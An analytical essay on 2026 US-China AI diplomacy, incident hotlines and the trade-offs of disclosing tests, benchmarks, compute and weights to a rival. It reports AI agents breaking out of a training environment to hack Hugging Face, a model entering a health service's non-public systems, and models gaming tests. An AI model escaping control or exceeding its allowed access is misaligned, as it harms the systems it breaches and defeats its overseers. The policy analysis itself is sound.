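By August, Chinese officials were privately worried that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon, according to Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In public, China was still promoting cheap, open AI for everyone. American and Chinese officials were preparing to discuss AI before President Xi's state visit to the United States on 24 September. At the end of August, China rebuked Anthropic and set out its terms for those talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

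The timing fits the idea that Mythos made talks more attractive to Beijing, and the officials' anxiety would explain why. But the evidence is weaker than it is for DeepSeek's fundraising, where people close to the decision named the cause. The leaders had trade and much else to discuss, and their governments had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Mythos probably made AI a more urgent topic at a summit that would have happened anyway.

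If the announcement did help, it did so by alarming China, because Anthropic had given China nothing reassuring. If Anthropic had said nothing in April, it might only have delayed that alarm until June, when Fable 5 went on sale.

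## What the United States and China tell each other about AI, and what more they could tell

Chinese officials learned about Mythos from a company's public announcement. In the months that followed, the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other directly about serious AI accidents. As of December 2026, American officials also expected to compare ways of testing new models with their Chinese counterparts, but the two governments had not agreed to reveal how capable their models were. Almost all of this disclosure is negotiated, but one part began with a promise that the United States made alone.

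### Human control of nuclear weapons

In its Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises that year, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

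American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI risks. Sullivan (2026) admits in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the meeting produced no significant results. But that November, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

This simple sentence took more than a year to negotiate. According to Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. The 2022 pledge probably helped, because the Americans were asking only for what they had already promised. But China did not respond quickly, and it promised less than the United States had. The joint statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American pledge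 also covers the information that reaches the president. A country could therefore keep to the joint statement even if an AI system convinced a general that missiles were on their way, as long as a human decided whether to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government can check the other's promise to keep humans in control. Both would probably have done so anyway, so they gave up little by promising. But China accepted some distance from Russia by agreeing, which is slightly better evidence of its intentions than the words alone.

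### The talks of 2026

The two governments then went more than two years without another official conversation about AI, which Xiao finds remarkable (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

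Events that summer gave the two countries more to discuss. In July a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of the company's training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists other incidents involving models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as part of the regular trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).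 Including AI in those talks gives it a regular place on the agenda, but it also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt discussion of AI accidents.

By 26 September both governments had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text that calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a Chinese text that calls it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

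In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the promise. The broader version is that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower is that no "major military operation" begins without a human. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break only the broader version. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

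The incident channel is just as loosely defined. In September, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

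The same article describes a test in June in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had no agreed threshold for deciding whether to report it.

### Why each side says it is talking

Bessent's public argument resembles the case for disclosure. He told reporters in September that moving from "opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, and he later said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. But he does not expect the dialogue to end the race. On 8 September he rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that China would not join one, and after Shenzhen he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

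Some former American officials value the talks as a source of intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the embassy in Beijing, says that talking shows Americans where China is going with AI. Without the talks, she argues, they would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities or "how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read her remarks would have the same reason to say less as Khrushchev had to reject Open Skies.

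Beijing says it wants to keep talking, though the foreign ministry's spokesman added on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Beijing Review, 2026). Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had set out two conditions: the United States should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and it should show that any rules also bind its own companies, for example by investigating them and submitting them to outside audits.

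*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has already met much of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. But the federal government keeps its rules for reviewing new models secret, so Beijing cannot see how strict they are. China has not been very open about its aims either. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the Chinese government has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks.

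Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. This fits the deterrence model, which predicts that a rival will take an offer to talk as a sign of weakness.

American critics worry that the talks might lead to enforceable limits. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against such limits, arguing that they would let other countries catch up. Other critics think the current plan will achieve too little. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), the Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani questions whether the two governments will use the alert system effectively and notes that private companies have no part in it.

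ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with exchanges of information that require little sacrifice and building up to closer cooperation. This is a practical way to prevent accidents, but Kydd's model suggests it will do less to build trust, since a hostile government would also be willing to take a step that requires almost no sacrifice.

### What laboratories already publish

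Governments are adding to a large amount of information that is already public. American laboratories usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the model's abilities, testing and known risks. They also publish safety research, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the incidents of July 2026.

System cards were one of the measures in Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the record of a workshop that OpenAI held with a research group at Berkeley. The participants also proposed:

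- crisis hotlines and sharing reports of incidents;
- labels or hidden marks that show where AI-generated content came from;
- joint attempts to make models misbehave, and table-top exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis;
- sharing datasets and tests.

Chinese developers tend to publish less about safety than American developers but release more of their technology. A column in Jewish World Review cites the research group Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. Several Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models' weights. A company can change its publication policy at any time, and a system card describes only what the company chose to test.

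The largest gaps in what the two countries tell each other concern unreleased models and military uses, and their governments may not know enough to fill them. Xiao points out that companies and universities have much of the expertise on advanced AI, while governments have the authority to deal with a crisis. An American official who promised to describe the country's best models would first have to get the information from several competing companies.

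### What a leading power could add

The table compares eight kinds of information that a leading AI power could give a rival.

| What it reveals | Fear this could ease | Could the rival check it? | What the rival or others could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | An accident was really an attack | Partly, from its own computer records | Knowledge of weak safeguards and strong abilities |
| Test methods | The leader releases models without testing them | Yes, by running the tests | Little, unless the tests concern weapons |
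| Safety techniques | The leader does not know how to control its AI | Yes, by trying them | More reliable AI, including military AI |
| Benchmark results | The leader is further ahead than it really is | Only for models it can use | A target to beat |
| Unreleased models | The leader is hiding a breakthrough | Hardly at all without access | A reason to hurry or attack |
| Computing power | The leader has a huge secret project | Partly, by satellite | Locations of data centres |
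| Training methods | The leader has some unknown technical advantage | Yes, but at great expense | A shorter route to the same ability |
| Weights | A released model has unknown abilities | To a large extent | The model itself |

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for people alive now and for future generations. But he thought openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. The winner might then be whoever refused to slow down for safety. The race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu give a similar result when a small lead is likely to decide the race.

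### Incident warnings

A quick warning could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose one of Norland's AI agents escapes from a test and breaks into Sudria's hospital computers. If Norland calls quickly and lists the accounts the agent has taken over, Sudria's engineers can shut it out sooner and check Norland's explanation against their own records.

A hostile Norland could also claim that a real attack was an accident. Suppose that 80 of every 100 intrusions from Norland are accidents and 20 are attacks. Norland reports every accident, but also reports half its attacks as accidents. Sudria receives 90 reports, of which 80, or 89%, are true. If Norland does not report an intrusion, Sudria can be certain that it was an attack.

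That certainty disappears if Norland misses some of its own accidents. Anthropic, for example, discovered only afterwards that its models had compromised three organisations in July. If Norland misses 30% of its accidents, it leaves 34 intrusions unreported, and 24 of these are accidents. An official in Sudria who assumed that silence meant an attack would be wrong about 70% of the time. The two governments would therefore need some idea of how well each detects its own accidents.

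An AI hotline would also need someone to answer it. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Ruhl (2024) proposed an AI hotline before the current talks, soon after the Geneva meeting, in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings to define what counts as an incident, share information, agree on how to report incidents and review them afterwards. Their model is the 1998 U.S.-China maritime agreement, which did little to help when an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. But the review they propose resembles the private annual meetings that helped American and Soviet admirals deal with dangerous behaviour.

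The United States could also explain an incident without asking for anything in return. The Center for American Progress suggests giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and letting them ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks honestly showing China what Americans are observing could be "a huge way to influence" it. Such a briefing would be somewhat credible because it is embarrassing to admit that a leading American company lost control of its agents. It might persuade Chinese officials to take the danger more seriously, but it might also persuade them that American agents were very good at hacking and that China needed some of its own.

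### Tests and safety techniques

Test methods are among the safer things to share, because they reveal little about how well a country's own models perform. If one country gives the other a test of whether a model will try to escape, the other can run it on its own models. The two governments can then discuss comparable results.

Some tests are more sensitive. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal which steps experts consider hardest. A developer could also train a model to pass a test without making it safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that joint work can expose such information, advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, or let one partner plant a back door in shared software. The paper suggests that research on verification and shared protocols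 may be particularly suitable for rivals to work on together. The closest Cold War precedent is the joint measurement of a nuclear explosion in Nevada in 1988.

Researchers disagree more about safety techniques. Shoker and colleagues describe performance and safety as separate lines of research, which lets laboratories publish safety work while keeping improvements in performance private. In their example, a model's ability to explain nuclear physics is performance, and its refusal to give details of bomb-making is safety. Bucknall and colleagues offer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, as a counterexample. Developers used it to make models better behaved, and it also made them more useful.

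A technique can even increase danger without making a model more intelligent. Suppose Sudria's army has kept AI out of its drones because the AI sometimes ignores orders. Norland, worried about accidents, publishes a way to make AI follow orders reliably. Accidents become less likely, but Sudria now feels able to send thousands of armed AI drones to the border.

The Center for American Progress nevertheless argues that the United States should consider publishing its research on controlling AI even if China publishes nothing in return. Americans would benefit if Chinese developers used the research, because an uncontrolled Chinese model could harm people everywhere. The same reasoning led McNaughton to describe coded locks for nuclear weapons in 1962. The argument is strongest for techniques that prevent a loss of control and add little to performance, and weaker for the details of a company's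 monitoring system, which hackers could also use to evade it.

### Benchmark results and hidden abilities

Benchmark results could calm a rival that had overestimated the leader, but could alarm one that had underestimated it. A rival can repeat the tests if it has access to the model. If the model is secret, the rival has to trust the published score. A low score is especially hard to trust because a developer can produce one by giving the model too little time or too few tools.

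Governments also have military reasons to hide some capabilities. Revealing a capability can strengthen deterrence or bargaining, but the rival may then find a way to defeat it. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied secret American capabilities in the late Cold War in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). They argue that a state is more likely to hide a capability if it is unique and the rival could easily defeat it, and more willing to reveal one if it has other means of doing the same job and does not expect the rival to develop an effective counter.

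Their theory helps explain what governments would be reluctant to share about AI. If Norland gave Sudria its list of fifty flaws in Sudria's banking software, Sudria could repair them, and the list would lose its military value. Norland can more safely announce that its model is good at finding flaws, because Sudria cannot repair flaws it has not found. But the announcement would reassure Sudria much less than the list would.

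### Unreleased models and the threat of sabotage

A rival may worry less about the models on sale than about those still inside the laboratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that depends on this hidden progress, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this arrangement, no state seeks superintelligence that could give it dominance over the others, because it knows its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as bombing data centres.

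For this to work, each state has to see roughly how far the others have got. A state that sees too little may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Openness would help with both problems, but it could also trigger an attack.

Suppose Sudria will sabotage Norland's project if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that Norland is close to superintelligence. If Sudria puts the chance at 40%, it will attack if Norland keeps its progress secret. If Norland discloses everything, Sudria will attack only if Norland is close, which by Sudria's own estimate is 40% likely. If Sudria instead puts the chance at 20%, it won't attack under secrecy, but full disclosure brings a 20% chance of attack by the same estimate. Full disclosure therefore reduces the risk of attack when the rival is already alarmed enough to attack, and increases it otherwise.

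Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that Norland would stay further from superintelligence if it knew Sudria was watching. That is possible, but Norland's government would need to know Sudria's limit and be able to restrain its own companies. Otherwise, a small unexpected advance could push Norland past that limit.

Even an honest government would struggle to prove that it had no better model in reserve. It could let inspectors examine the models it declared, but they would need much wider access to rule out others. Access that wide would expose other secrets, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. Sullivan similarly argues that arms control inspectors can count missiles but would find it much harder to count algorithms or discover everything a given algorithm can do.

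### Computing power

The chips used to train AI are easier to check than the models. A large data centre needs land, electricity and cooling, much of which is visible in satellite images. Suppose a building in Norland uses 150 megawatts. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the building can hold roughly 100,000 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work, the building could do about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in a 90-day training run.

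This gives Sudria a rough upper limit on what Norland could train in that building in that time. Sudria still would not know whether Norland was using the chips to train a new model or to answer questions for millions of customers. A more efficient training method could also produce a better model with the same number of chips. Figures for computing power could help inspectors decide where to look for the differences that Katzke and Futerman expect between work on superintelligence and civilian AI, but inspectors could not tell the two apart from those figures alone.

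Publishing the location of a data centre helps an attacker, though probably not much if the building is already visible from space. China would have a further reason to refuse. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. A full account of China's computing power would show American officials which sources of chips to cut off next. The United States has no equivalent fear of Chinese export controls on AI chips, so China would risk more in an equal exchange of figures.

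### Training methods and weights

Disclosing training methods offers the worst balance of harm and reassurance. It could show that the leader had no mysterious technical advantage, but a rival would usually learn more about how to catch up than about the leader's intentions. The Smyth Report similarly helped Soviet officials decide which factories to build.

Rivals can also get some of this knowledge without companies publishing it. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on a large scale. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, letting a rival use a model may be enough to give away some of the model's ability.

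Releasing a model's weights reveals still more. A rival can then run, test and adapt the model without trusting its developer, although tests may not uncover every ability. Criminals and any other government with enough computers can do the same, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

China's open models provide a recent test of how a rival responds to such a release. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone, including American engineers, could download and examine. Xiao says Silicon Valley was shocked at how close Chinese models had come to the American frontier. Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had copied American models, and Bessent floated sanctions against them. Moonshot was seeking users, not trying to reassure the American government, and the accusations of copying made the reaction worse. Still, this easily checked release increased American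 alarm because it revealed a smaller gap than many Americans had expected.

Open weights can also help a rival in an emergency. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The defenders could use it without waiting for the Chinese government to respond, but an attacker could have downloaded the same model.
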